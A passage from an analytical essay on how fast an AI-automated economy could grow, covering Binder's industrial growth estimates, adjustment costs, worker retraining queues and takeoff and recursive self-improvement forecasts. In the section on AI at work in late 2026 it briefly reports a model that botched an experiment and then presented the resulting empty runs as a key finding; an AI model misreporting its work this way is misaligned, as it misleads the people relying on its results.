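Miners usually dig the richest ores first, and if the metal content of the ore halves, they must process twice as much rock to get the same amount of metal. Binder estimates that over the first several doublings of the economy, mines for copper, nickel, lead and zinc would need two to three times as much capital per tonne, and iron mines about 1.5 times as much. Mining is such a small industry that these increases together lower the growth rate by only about 0.02. Manufacturers could also replace scarce metals, for example by using aluminium instead of copper in power cables.

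Oil is a more serious limit. Building enough capital to quadruple the economy would use up most of the remaining oil. Coal would last much longer, but burning it on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate. With plants running around the clock, the economy would grow at 0.79 a year on today's fuels, 0.50 on nuclear power, and 0.45 on solar panels and batteries. The solar figure assumes only four hours of storage, which Binder agrees is too little for a reliable supply.

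He also allows for construction lags, with an average wait of one month for equipment and six months for structures, which corresponds to about a year of construction. A year is ambitious for today's industry, though Tesla built its Shanghai plant in less time.

| Cost added at each step | Growth at today's operating hours | Growth around the clock |
|---|---|---|
| None, with free labour | 0.61 | 0.85 |
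| Robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| Twice as much capital for mining and fuel extraction | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| Construction and delivery lags | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| Consumption | 0.23 | 0.32 |

Consumption therefore slows growth more than any of the physical costs. Binder estimates it with a standard formula for how much a planner would choose to save, (*g* − *ρ*)/*θ*, where *ρ* is the yearly rate at which people discount future consumption and *θ* measures how much they dislike uneven consumption over time. Values of 10% for *ρ* and 1.5 for *θ* closely reproduce his results. In the right-hand column, the planner then reinvests a little over half of net output, a larger share than South Korea invested during its boom.

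### Growing from a small seed

The von Neumann rate describes an economy that already has the right mix of industries. To estimate how long one would take to emerge, Binder first uses a simple model in which investors build a small automated sector inside the existing economy. Each year they give it a share *s* of the old economy's output, *Y*. The new sector reinvests everything it makes and grows at rate *g*, so its capital *k* changes by

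dk/dt = gk + sY

Starting from nothing, its capital reaches (*sY*/*g*)(e^(*gt*) − 1) after *t* years. Total output has doubled once the new sector produces as much as the old economy. If *v* is the capital-output ratio, this happens when *k* equals *vY*. Setting the two expressions for *k* equal and solving for time gives

T = (1/g) × ln(1 + gv/s)

The table uses a capital-output ratio of 3.

| Share of output diverted | Years to double when *g* is 0.3 | When *g* is 0.6 | When *g* is 0.8 |
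|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 6.9 | 4.5 | 3.7 |
| 5% | 9.8 | 6.0 | 4.9 |
| 1% | 15.0 | 8.7 | 6.9 |
| 0.1% | 22.7 | 12.5 | 9.7 |

About 13% of American GDP goes into physical capital, so Binder treats that share as a rough upper limit on the seed. In his example, cutting the seed from 13% to 0.1% of GDP delays the first doubling only from about five years to about twelve. The seed is then 130 times smaller, but it needs only seven extra doublings to catch up, each taking about 14 months when *g* is 0.6. Changing *g* matters much more. When *g* is 0.3, even the largest seed takes almost seven years to reach the first doubling.

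In the United States, 0.1% of GDP is roughly $30 billion a year, about 4% of what Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta expect to invest in 2026. Binder's formula probably overestimates how fast seeds that small would grow. A $30 billion sector could not include a steelworks, a copper mine and a chip plant, all of efficient size. It would have to buy most of its supplies from the old economy, and those supplies could become more expensive or run short.

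### Why energy doubles last

Binder then modelled the transition industry by industry, using the 71-industry version of the tables. A planner decides where to invest each year, but net trade stays fixed and consumption cannot fall below today's level. The planner begins by expanding the industries that make capital goods, because having more capital goods makes almost any long-term goal easier to reach.

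Machinery and metals double within months because they are a small part of today's economy, so a modest transfer of resources can expand them a great deal. Electricity and other utilities take the longest to double of the industries that matter most for growth, because they are already large and every increase in supply requires expensive power stations and lines. Since every industry uses energy, Binder treats utility output as the best single measure of the economy's physical size.

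With free labour and today's operating hours, utilities take 4.1 years to double. Paying for robots and computing raises this to 4.3 years, and running plants around the clock cuts it to 2.4. The next table adds limits on saving and an average construction lag to the round-the-clock case.

| Highest share of output saved | Average lag | Years until utilities double | Years until they quadruple |
|---|---|---|---|
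| 50% | None | 2.6 | 4.5 |
| 50% | 6 months | 4.3 | 6.6 |
| 50% | 1 year | 5.8 | 8.4 |
| 30% | None | 3.8 | 6.6 |
| 30% | 6 months | 5.3 | 8.5 |
| 30% | 1 year | 6.7 | Over 10 |

Binder's most plausible range for the first doubling is four to five years. The second takes little more than half as long, because by then the economy has most of the machinery and metals industries it needs. Saving more than about 70% of output does not help, since factories that make capital goods can't absorb the money any faster.

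Taking apart existing buildings and equipment would save a few months at most. Much of the country's capital is housing, shops and hospitals, which people still use and contain little that a factory needs. Binder expects investors to outbid other buyers for machinery and builders in the short run, so physical goods would become more expensive. Factories might hire more people for a while.

The model's robot population passes 20 million around the fourth year, which is broadly compatible with Denain and Rivière's estimated ceilings on robot production. However, the model divides the economy into only 71 industries, too few to show many real shortages. For example, gas turbine and tractor makers both belong to the machinery industry, so the planner can expand turbine production as if any machinery plant could make turbines. Buyers currently wait about five years for a turbine, and the first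 doubling of electricity supply would be slower if tractor plants were hard to convert.

### AI directing human workers

Binder starts his clock when machines can already do every job. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar expect an earlier stage in which AI systems tell human workers what to do. In their 2025 analysis for the research organisation Forethought, they divide an industrial explosion into three stages:

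- AI-directed human labour raises physical output about tenfold within a few years.
- Robots replace human workers, and robot factories can copy themselves about once a year with current physical technology.
- Nanotechnology lets machines build structures of almost any kind from very small parts.

Their estimate for robot factories is close to Binder's. If AI-directed workers did raise output tenfold first, the transition would be much easier, because the economy would have plenty of machinery and power before it needed many robots.

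Judging by the differences between today's factories, though, better instructions alone would fall far short of a tenfold increase. In a typical American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile gets about 50% more output from the same inputs than the average plant. Binder attributes only about a third of the spread in productivity to management, research, computing and education, the things AI could most easily improve. The rest of a tenfold increase would have to come from new technology, longer operating hours and a great deal of new equipment, and the equipment would face the same construction lags as before.

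### Faster methods and physical limits

Binder's main estimates assume 2017 production methods, although firms chose those methods when labour was expensive. An automated firm needs no offices, canteens or drivers' cabs. Dropping capital and services that exist only for human workers would bring the growth rate to 0.88 a year, after allowing for shortened construction lags. Binder is more confident in this change than in the others.

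Firms could also build cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. In an economy that doubles every year, a machine that lasts 30 years is a negligible part of the capital stock for most of its life, so most of the money spent on durability is wasted. Firms might return to older production methods. A steel mill in 1947 used more workers and less machinery per tonne than a modern one, which would be an advantage if robots made labour cheap. Binder calculates that the von Neumann rate of the American economy with free labour has more than halved since 1947.

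Combining such changes gives a central estimate of 1 to 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months. The evidence for this is much weaker, because Binder took the limits on lighter equipment from engineering estimates by the AI system Claude that were not based on measurements, and because many goods from 1947 are hard to compare with their modern equivalents.

*The AI Industrial Explosion* examines how fast the laws of physics would allow energy production to grow. A power system's growth is limited by how quickly it generates as much energy as was used to make it. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and generates 10 megajoules a day, it reaches that point in ten days, so a stock of such panels cannot grow faster than 10% a day. Today's solar panels take about a year to generate the energy used to make them.

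Binder designed a system to minimise this time. Thin plastic films with solar cells inside would lie directly on the ground and last only one year, and iron ore batteries would store power for the night. With power lines 1,000 kilometres long, the system would take about ten days to generate as much energy as was used to make it. When he included the energy needed to build the factories and the delays in production, he estimated that the system could double every 16 days. Other versions took between 9 and 23 days to double.

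This limit applies to one industry and is weak evidence of how fast a whole economy would grow. The solar cells have not reached large-scale production, and a key battery catalyst has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests. Binder also thinks robots and chips could be harder to multiply than solar panels because they need longer supply chains. In his model of present technology, making energy free would raise the maximum growth rate only from 1.15 to about 1.5.

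### Steep costs and scarce parts

Even with its construction lags, Binder's model lets the economy install any amount of capital at the ordinary price. The quadratic adjustment cost from the standard model is easy to add. Suppose the capital stock can produce new goods worth 80% of its own value each year, and ignore depreciation. Those goods have to cover both the new capital and the cost of installing it quickly, so

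g + (a/2)g² = 0.8

| Value of *a* | Growth without a lag | Doubling time | Growth with a six-month lag | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.9 years | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
| 1 | 0.61 | 1.1 years | 0.50 | 1.4 years |
| 2 | 0.52 | 1.3 years | 0.44 | 1.6 years |
| 5 | 0.40 | 1.7 years | 0.35 | 2.0 years |
| 10 | 0.31 | 2.2 years | 0.29 | 2.4 years |

An *a* of 5 halves the growth rate when there is no lag, but even with an *a* of 10 the economy doubles in less than two and a half years. The estimates from individual factories were 0.2 or less. Adjustment costs could keep growth near its present rate only if they rose much more steeply than the quadratic formula implies.

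A shortage of one essential part is a different problem, because higher prices may add little supply for years. Advanced chips are the most likely example. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the capital an automated economy needs, and that manufacturers can make up for long lead times by expanding the industry. He acknowledged that he had not studied chips in detail and that his broad industry categories might hide a bottleneck.

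His reply works better for an economy that is already growing steadily. If chip output doubled every year and a plant took two years to build, the plants under construction would always have three times the capacity of those in operation. Chip makers could manage that if they had started building early enough, but they would not have done so when rapid growth began. A chip's small share of total cost would not help a robot maker who could not get one. Something similar happened in the recent memory shortage, when even soaring prices could not bring new plants into operation quickly.

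Binder's planner, like the one in GATE, knows what the economy will need and can build it in the right order, whereas private firms have to guess. One commenter on Forethought's podcast with Binder argued that his work shows an industrial explosion is possible but shows "very little about its likelihood".

### Jobs that still need people

Full automation is the assumption that matters most. Coey explains in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that many economists expect growth to be held back by "weak links", which are steps in production that people cannot skip and machines cannot speed up. Coey describes a model by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti in which AI makes output only 4% higher by 2040, and a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100.

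Binder replies that a few such tasks would matter less than they seem to. If people were still necessary for one task in 20, workers from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. He expects that AI could probably do the last task too by then.

The strength of this reply depends on how much work remains for people. If they still had to do a quarter of it, production could grow only fourfold, or two doublings, before it ran short of labour. Retraining would also take time if the remaining jobs were highly skilled. But Binder is right that many jobs people would prefer to keep, such as singing or looking after children, have no effect on how fast factories can build other factories, which depends instead on jobs in construction, mining, machining and repair.

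### Diminishing returns and land

Samuel Hammond made a broader case against explosive growth in *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023), which responds to Erdil and Besiroglu and to an earlier report by Davidson. He expects AI to speed up growth, perhaps dramatically, but can't imagine the world economy growing by 30% a year for long.

One of Hammond's objections concerns diminishing returns. In the simplest model of a fully automated economy, output is proportional to capital raised to a power *α*, and steady explosive growth requires *α* to be exactly 1. If *α* is even slightly lower, each new machine adds less than the last and growth eventually fades, while if it is higher, growth accelerates without limit. Hammond calls this a knife-edge condition and thinks forecasters have effectively assumed their conclusion.

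He is right about the very long run, but mild diminishing returns matter much less for the first few doublings. If *α* were 0.95, a tenfold increase in capital would lower output per unit of capital by only 11%, and a thousandfold increase would lower it by 29%. An economy could therefore grow enormously before diminishing returns this mild slowed it much.

Hammond also cites evidence that new ideas are becoming harder to find, with American research productivity halving every 13 years. This evidence is a stronger reply to Erdil and Besiroglu than to Binder. In Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, growth accelerates because a larger economy produces more innovation. Binder's calculation doesn't rely on new ideas, because a second copy of a factory can produce as much as the first without any research.

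An automated economy that kept copying itself would eventually run out of land for solar panels. In the design from Binder's energy study, panels on all the world's land would supply about 6,000 terawatts, a little over eight doublings from his present-day figure of 18 terawatts. Long before then, the panels would compete for space with farms, forests and towns. At 100 terawatts they would cover less than 2% of the land, but they would need more iodine and caesium than known reserves contain. Manufacturers could get more iodine from seawater at a higher cost, and Binder thinks they could design cells without caesium.

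### Who would buy the output

Hammond's most interesting objection is that people are the final consumers of what an economy makes, and they want only so much of any one thing. If owners of capital spent all their income on more capital, he argues, production would exceed consumption and profits would collapse, as they did for the builders of China's empty cities. When one product becomes cheap, people spend their money on something else, often services that depend on other people. The share of spending that goes to manufactured goods would then shrink, however fast factories multiplied.

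Binder points out that most of the world is still far from having enough. Giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, or over three doublings. Governments might also want weapons, and an arms race has no obvious limit. But demand also depends on what people can pay. Trammell and Korinek find that full automation would sharply reduce labour's share of income, while wages could rise or fall. If most people owned little capital and received no transfers, much of the world might be unable to buy the houses and appliances it needs.

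Hammond and Binder also measure different things. Hammond is sceptical of a sustained 30% rise in GDP, which values goods at market prices. Binder counts physical output and does not convert it into GDP, because he expects prices of manufactured goods to collapse. An economy could produce eight times as much steel and electricity while its measured GDP rose much less. Demand therefore seems a weak reason to doubt that physical output would double a few times, but a good reason to doubt that growth would continue at the same pace for decades.

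### Permission to build

Governments could also decide not to allow such rapid construction. Hammond doubts that existing institutions would survive it. He compares China's fast growth to a car accelerating from 0 to 60 miles per hour in four seconds, which a passenger can survive, and explosive growth to going from 60 to 600 in the same time, which could be deadly. He thinks such growth would require massive violations of property rights and very different institutions, because the present ones could not support so much economic activity.

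Binder agrees that regulation would slow the process but thinks competition would make it very hard to stop. If one American state banned the robots, factories would open in another. If the United States held back and China did not, China would soon have a far larger industrial base. If output doubled every year, a two-year lead would mean four times the production, so any country that held back would fall far behind.

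Binder writes that an automated economy could be built almost anywhere, but that argument applies better to factories than to chips. Most of the world's advanced chips come from a few plants in Taiwan, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest patterns. A country that welcomed robots but could not buy chips would struggle to start. The governments that control these suppliers could therefore delay an industrial explosion in many other countries, at least until someone built a second supply chain.

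## Whether AI would lower the costs of adjustment

All the measured adjustment costs and construction lags come from economies in which people did the planning, engineering, training and managing. If AI could do that work quickly and cheaply, those figures would be too high for an AI-driven expansion. AI could do less to speed up the curing of concrete, which takes about 28 days to reach the strength engineers usually design for.

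### Which parts of the delay AI could remove

| Part of the project | What AI could do cheaply | What would still take time | Measured size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Drawings, calculations, cost estimates | Physical tests, a licensed engineer's approval | Roughly 5–20% of the cost of a chemical plant |
| Permits | Applications, replies to officials | Field surveys, public comment, decisions, lawsuits | 1–1.5 years for a large American chip plant |
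| Procurement | Finding suppliers, comparing bids | Manufacturing, shipping | 2–3 years for a transformer, about 5 for a gas turbine |
| Construction | Schedules, instructions for workers | Digging, lifting, welding | 13 months for a chip plant in Taiwan, 24 in the United States |
| Installing equipment | Control software, fault-finding | Trial runs | Perhaps 8 months at a Taiwanese chip plant |
| Reorganising the firm | New procedures, software, training material | Lost production, staff consent, liability, customers' trust | About 20% of a factory's profits in a year when it invests |

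The eight months is only the gap between two estimates of how long Taiwanese chip plants take, so it is very rough.

AI can speed up the paperwork for a permit, but not some of the waiting. American federal agencies took an average of 4.5 years to complete an environmental impact statement between 2010 and 2018, according to the White House's Council on Environmental Quality. The rules required only about three months between publishing a draft and making a decision. Most of the remaining time was spent on studies, drafting, revision and waiting for busy officials. AI could shorten much of this, but surveys of nesting birds would still have to be done in the nesting season.

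Making documents cheaper to prepare does not shorten a legal waiting period. DCD's *European Commission proposes energy and water efficiency disclosure rules for data centers* reports that the proposed rules face a two-month scrutiny period. According to DCD, the board of Loudoun County, Virginia, which has one of the world's largest clusters of data centres, voted in September 2026 to pause new applications for them. Even a developer with a flawless application would have to wait or go elsewhere. Opponents can also use AI, and if it makes objections and lawsuits cheaper, some permits might take longer.

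Builders also need skilled workers. Kalser (2026), in *Data center employers face acute shortage of skilled workers, report finds*, reports a warning about the shortage from Kelly Services, a staffing firm that earns money from recruitment. Kelly suggests hiring from telecommunications companies and grid operators, but data centres need the grid operators' engineers to stay where they are. Good AI instructions could help a less experienced worker do more, but an American electrician usually trains for four or five years and needs a licence for much of the work.

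A simple formula shows how much faster planning would help. If AI makes a share *p* of a project *k* times faster, and the stages follow one another, then

new duration ÷ old duration = 1 − p + p/k

A typical American chip plant takes 38 months to complete, 14 of them before construction starts, so the pre-construction share, *p*, is 0.37. If AI made this planning stage ten times faster, the project would take about 25 months, and even instant planning would only reduce that to 24. If the site also had to wait seven years for a grid connection, faster planning would not get the plant running any sooner.

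Because firms spend little before construction starts, faster planning would mainly bring forward the first wave of new plants. To raise the growth rate after that, AI would have to shorten construction and installation.

### Copying a manager

Edith Penrose thought that firms could grow only as fast as experienced managers could train new ones. AI could loosen that limit, because a developer trains a model once and every copy has the same skills. A company opening ten plants could run the same planning system in all of them, whereas today it would need ten experienced teams. The company would still have to give each copy its plant's records, and those would leave out much of what good workers know.

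AI agents may soon be plentiful. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives an upper estimate of nearly 2 billion, assuming they run on cheap models. Epoch AI estimates that the price of AI is falling 13-fold a year. At that rate, planning work that costs $1,000 in computing today would cost $77 in a year and about $6 in two. But not all of these agents would be good engineers, and cheap models may not be able to do the difficult work.

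Suppose AI halved the convex adjustment cost, *a*, from 5 to 2.5 by taking over planning and training. If capital can produce 80% of its own value each year and there is no construction lag, growth would rise from 40% to 49%. The gain is useful but limited, because the economy still has to make the capital itself.

New firms could avoid some adjustment costs. A company that starts with AI has no staff to retrain, no old software to connect and no managers to persuade. Atkeson and Kehoe's model of electrification supports this, because the transition is slow only when firms have built up a lot of knowledge about the old technology. Starting afresh works best where customers can switch easily. A new software company can take business from an old one within months, but a new cement company needs a quarry, a kiln and a permit, however few people it employs.

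### The normal-technology argument

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect most of the delay to remain. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they predict that AI will transform the economy over decades, as earlier general-purpose technologies did. They distinguish between inventing new AI methods, developing useful products and deciding to adopt them, and argue that each has its own speed limit. A laboratory breakthrough therefore does little to speed up a hospital's decision to rely on it. They present this forecast as their median expectation and give no probabilities.

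Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to spend more and more of their working time controlling AI. If they are right, human attention would still limit the economy even if AI were cheap, because a factory could change only as fast as its staff could check the plans.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026) expect rapid progress in AI to continue and call the technology transformative, but they still argue, as before, that human and organisational change will determine how quickly it has its effects. They give the example of medicine, where AI may well find drugs faster, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and the need to protect patients. They ask whether regulators could redesign the trials, perhaps by letting computer simulations replace some tests.

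This makes their position less pessimistic about speed than it first seems. If institutions can redesign a trial, the delay is partly a choice, and the historical figures are not a fixed limit. But Kapoor and colleagues also point to public resistance to self-driving cars, which they say are safer than human drivers. Better engineering did not remove the delay in that case, because the technology worked but still needed public consent.

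Unlike an electric motor, a capable AI system might redraw a factory's floor plan and teach its foremen to use it. Past transitions such as electrification are therefore a poor guide to how long the planning and teaching would take, but a better guide to how long owners keep sound old buildings and how long people take to trust a new supplier.

### AI at work in late 2026

To lower adjustment costs, AI must finish real work to a professional standard. Epoch AI's researchers tested this by giving six models 11 tasks from the organization's own work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The graders used the standards they apply to their own colleagues.

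*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that the two leading models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the requirements. That was still a failure, because a manager would have rejected or revised every piece of work. The models did better on clearly defined tasks than on those that needed judgement. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then reported the empty runs as a key finding about those models' abilities.

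In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six models, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. None met the employee standard, not even the two that lead Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. Until a model meets it, a firm saves only the time the job would have taken, minus the time needed to find and correct the model's mistakes.

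Once a model passes a firm's test of a task, the firm can quickly change how it does that task. Epoch AI dropped one basic chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Epoch AI now partly automates that step.

The Remote Labor Index covers work closer to factory design, including architecture and computer-aided design. Human judges compare an AI agent's work on real freelance projects with what a paid professional delivered. At first, the best agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 did so on 15.8% by July 2026. Better software around the models probably accounts for some of the improvement.

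Results are weaker when an agent has to find a new method. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to invent a technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. The best agents achieved 15% of the published technique's gains, after using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. This test covered only one technique, but when Kapoor and colleagues asked agents to do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers.

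Some accounts of AI describe a growing gap between tasks whose results are easy to check and open-ended ones. If that pattern holds, AI should first cut the cost of structural calculations, control software and permit forms, where a simulator or a rulebook can expose errors. The cost of deciding how to reorganise an old factory would take longer to fall, because the manager may not know for a year whether the advice was good.

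### When displaced workers have to queue

AI agents need little retraining, but the people they replace may need a lot. *Too fast to adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) models an economy that can retrain only a limited number of workers each year. It compares two cases that differ only in speed, with AI eventually automating 35% of work in both. Adoption takes 14.6 years to go from 10% to 90% of its final level in the slower case and 4.4 years in the faster one.

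Displaced workers join a queue, and the number who move into new jobs each year is

completions = Z(1 − e^(−ρU/Z))

*U* is the number of people in the queue, and *Z* is the most the system can handle in a year. *ρ* is the rate at which a worker would finish without congestion. Levy Yeyati sets *ρ* at 1.26 a year, based on American training records, so a worker would take nine and a half months on average to finish.

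| People in the queue, relative to yearly capacity | Completion rate per worker, per year | Average time to finish at that rate | Extra completions a year from one more worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 1.26 | 9.5 months | 1.26 |
| Equal to capacity | 0.72 | 17 months | 0.36 |
| Three times capacity | 0.33 | 37 months | 0.03 |

When the queue equals a year's capacity, a newcomer finishes at a rate of 0.72 a year but raises total completions by only 0.36 a year, because half of the newcomer's progress displaces that of other people in the queue. As waits grow, more people give up and move to disability benefits or retirement. Those who finish enter their new occupations at the same time, which lowers wages there and makes staying in the queue less attractive. In the main scenario, the share of displaced workers who leave the labour force for good rises from 8% with slow adoption to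 26% with fast adoption.

Levy Yeyati then adds one more displaced worker at the peak of the slower transition. That worker's own transition loss equals 1.22 years of average earnings, and the loss to other people in the queue equals 1.29 years. If the worker is instead displaced five years after the peak, the loss to others is 0.46 years. These figures are discounted at 4% a year to the start of the transition, which accounts for some of the fall. Valued at the time of each displacement, the losses to others would be about 1.7 and 0.75 years.

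An employer that does not bear these losses may automate at the peak even when waiting would be better for society. In the model, moving from the slower adoption path to the faster one is worthwhile only if AI eventually raises labour productivity by at least 7.2%, or by at least 12% if time outside work is assumed to have no value.

The main weakness is that nobody has measured retraining capacity, as Levy Yeyati acknowledges. He sets it equal to peak displacement in the slower case, 2.6% of the workforce a year, and also assumes the shape of the congestion curve. Doubling capacity cuts the loss to others at the peak from 1.29 years to 0.31, and halving it raises the loss to 1.85. In the United States, 2.6% of the workforce is about 4.5 million people. The main federal programme trained about 37,000 displaced workers in its 2024 year, but many more people learn on the job, pay for their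 own courses or find similar work without retraining.

AI could add retraining capacity. Retraining needs instructors, counsellors, places on courses, recognised qualifications and time. AI tutors could cheaply do the work of instructors and counsellors, but they could not provide a welding bench or persuade an employer to accept a new certificate. If they helped to double capacity, the loss to others would fall by three quarters.

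An employer can install machines before the people it dismissed find other work, so a long queue does not directly slow automation, but it slows industries that need those people, such as electrical contracting. Long queues might also turn voters against rapid change, though the model does not include politics.

### Signs that the costs are falling

Total construction time is a poor measure during a boom. Buyers may wait longer for turbines and grid connections even while AI makes design much faster. A fair comparison would follow individual stages at plants of the same type. Several changes would be good evidence:

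- Engineers spend far fewer hours designing and starting up a standard plant, and it works as reliably as before.
- Older factories lose less output when they adopt AI, and recover sooner, so the dip in the productivity J-curve becomes shallower.
- Insurers cover work that no person has checked, at about the price they charge for an engineer's.
- Firms expand much faster than usual without paying more for each unit of installed capital.
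- Displaced workers find new jobs as quickly when many are looking as when few are.

Levy Yeyati considers the last of these the natural next thing to measure, along with how quickly retraining capacity can grow.

Company accounts showed little sign of lower costs by October 2026. Linford (2026), in *Margins stay flat outside big tech as workers gain leverage*, reports that the chief economist of Apollo, an investment firm, found flat profit margins and flat inflation-adjusted revenue per worker at 493 large companies outside the seven biggest technology firms. Revenue per worker is the more informative measure, because margins can stay flat when competition forces companies to pass savings on to customers. Neither figure distinguishes firms that found reorganisation expensive from firms that had not tried it. Researchers would also need to know how much each company had changed its work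 and what it had spent on doing so.

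## What slow capital implies for takeoff forecasts

An AI laboratory can run a better algorithm on all its chips within days, but a chip maker needs about two years to open a new plant. Two forecasters can therefore agree about the technology and still give very different takeoff speeds if one is forecasting AI software and the other steel output. Forecasters mostly predict faster growth in AI software, the compute stock, measured output or physical industry, and slow capital affects some of these much more than others.

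### Christiano's test for a slow takeoff

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano defined an economic takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, and as fast otherwise. At 3% growth, output takes about 23 years to double, so either doubling would be extraordinary.

A "slow" takeoff could still be very quick. Suppose world output grew by 5%, 10%, 20% and 45% in successive years and then doubled in the fifth. The takeoff would count as slow because output would have doubled over the first four years (1.05 × 1.10 × 1.20 × 1.45 is 2.01) before doubling in a single year. If growth speeds up steadily, the takeoff counts as fast only when the growth rate roughly doubles or more than doubles every year.

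Binder's industrial estimates easily meet the test. He expects the first doubling of physical output to take four to five years after full automation, and the second to take a little more than half as long. Even without construction lags, the second doubling would take almost two years, so output would more than double over a four-year period before it could double in a single year.

The comparison is imperfect because Binder estimates American physical output, while Christiano's test uses world output at market prices. Measured output would probably rise more slowly, making a one-year doubling even less likely. A fast economic takeoff would therefore have to come mainly from things that need few new factories, such as software and office services, which is roughly how GATE gets 23% growth in 2027.

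The test also doesn't measure AI capability, which could go from human level to far beyond it in a few months while world output was still growing at 5%.

### Davidson's compute-centric model

Tom Davidson made an influential early estimate of capability takeoff in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). He measured takeoff from the point when AI could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks to the point when it could do all of them. "Readily" meant firms could make the necessary changes within a year if they prioritized them, so the definition left out much of the adjustment that slows real firms.

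Davidson's best guess was that training the second kind of AI would take about 10,000 times as much effective compute as training the first. Companies could close this gap by spending more, buying better chips and improving their algorithms. Progress would speed up as AI helped more with the research. His median estimate for the whole takeoff was about three years.

Recent growth rates imply a similar result even without help from AI. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010 and that algorithmic efficiency triples each year. Together they raise effective compute 12- to 15-fold a year, which would close a 10,000-fold gap in about three and a half years. If training compute stopped growing, better algorithms alone would take more than eight years to close the gap.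 Slow capital could therefore more than double the length of a capability takeoff, unless AI made research much faster.

### When AI research speeds itself up

Software progress could avoid most capital limits because an improvement works on chips that companies already own and doesn't require a new factory. For example, Cunningham and colleagues note that the computing needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell about 700-fold by 2026.

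Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI helps to build better AI. Cunningham and colleagues ask when it would keep accelerating with no extra researchers or computing power. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

return to research × research effort gained per unit of capability × capability gained from better algorithms > 1

The return to research is the percentage by which algorithmic efficiency grows for each 1% growth in research effort. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Each doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. The condition then holds if one more point raises research effort by at least 15%.

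They estimate that each point has recently raised productivity by about 9%. Anthropic's staff reported that the Claude Mythos Preview model made them four times as productive, and models had improved by about 16 points since early 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear benefit. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded. At that rate, one extra point leads to about 0.56 of another, which leads to 0.32 of another, and the effect fades after adding a total of 1.3 further points. To reach 15% per point, the staff would have had to become more than nine times as productive.

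This result depends on uncertain estimates. One estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite has algorithmic efficiency growing tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. But Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. A twofold gain, the top of the range in a 2026 survey of technical workers, would be worth only 4% per point, below either threshold. They also expect the value of a point to keep rising as models improve.

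Growth accelerates more easily when several fields help one another. Suppose a 1% improvement in software raises the yearly amount of software progress by 0.6%, and a 1% improvement in chips raises it by another 0.5%. Suppose also that chip progress rises by 0.6% with a 1% improvement in chips and by 0.5% with a 1% improvement in software. If only software improved, its growth rate would fall, because each 1% improvement would raise yearly progress by only 0.6%. If both fields improve by 1%, each makes 1.1% more progress a year, so their growth rates rise.

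Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, work out this condition for a network of research fields. They add an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5% automation of other fields produce a singularity, meaning infinite growth in the model, within six years. No real economy could grow infinitely, so the result is better read as a sign of strong acceleration than as a date. They find that bottlenecks do not prevent the singularity if task automation advances fast enough.

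The feedback loops most likely to sustain an acceleration in AI progress are also the slowest. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives a chance of about 50% that better software alone would be enough, 65% for better chip technology and 80% for making more chips. The last figure may be highest because building more plants increases chip production without requiring new ideas. But both hardware loops are slower than the software loop, because better chips have to be manufactured and new plants have to be built.

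Adding researchers may also help less than these models assume. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out that in standard models, each doubling of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. A million AI researchers could work on a million ideas, but many of the ideas would be similar, and some could not be tried until work on others had finished. The essay still concludes that automated research would probably produce an explosion, but later.

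### Where chips become the limit again

AI systems that do research need chips to run on and more chips to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development computing in 2024 for experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. If ten times as many AI researchers had to share the same chips, each could run only a tenth as many experiments. How far better thinking can replace experiments is unknown. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this, but their results were inconclusive.

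Some algorithms also work well only at large scale. Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimated that algorithmic efficiency has improved by 2.5 times a year for the largest models but only 1.5 times for small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme formula:

capability = (the smaller of *A* and *T*) × *T*

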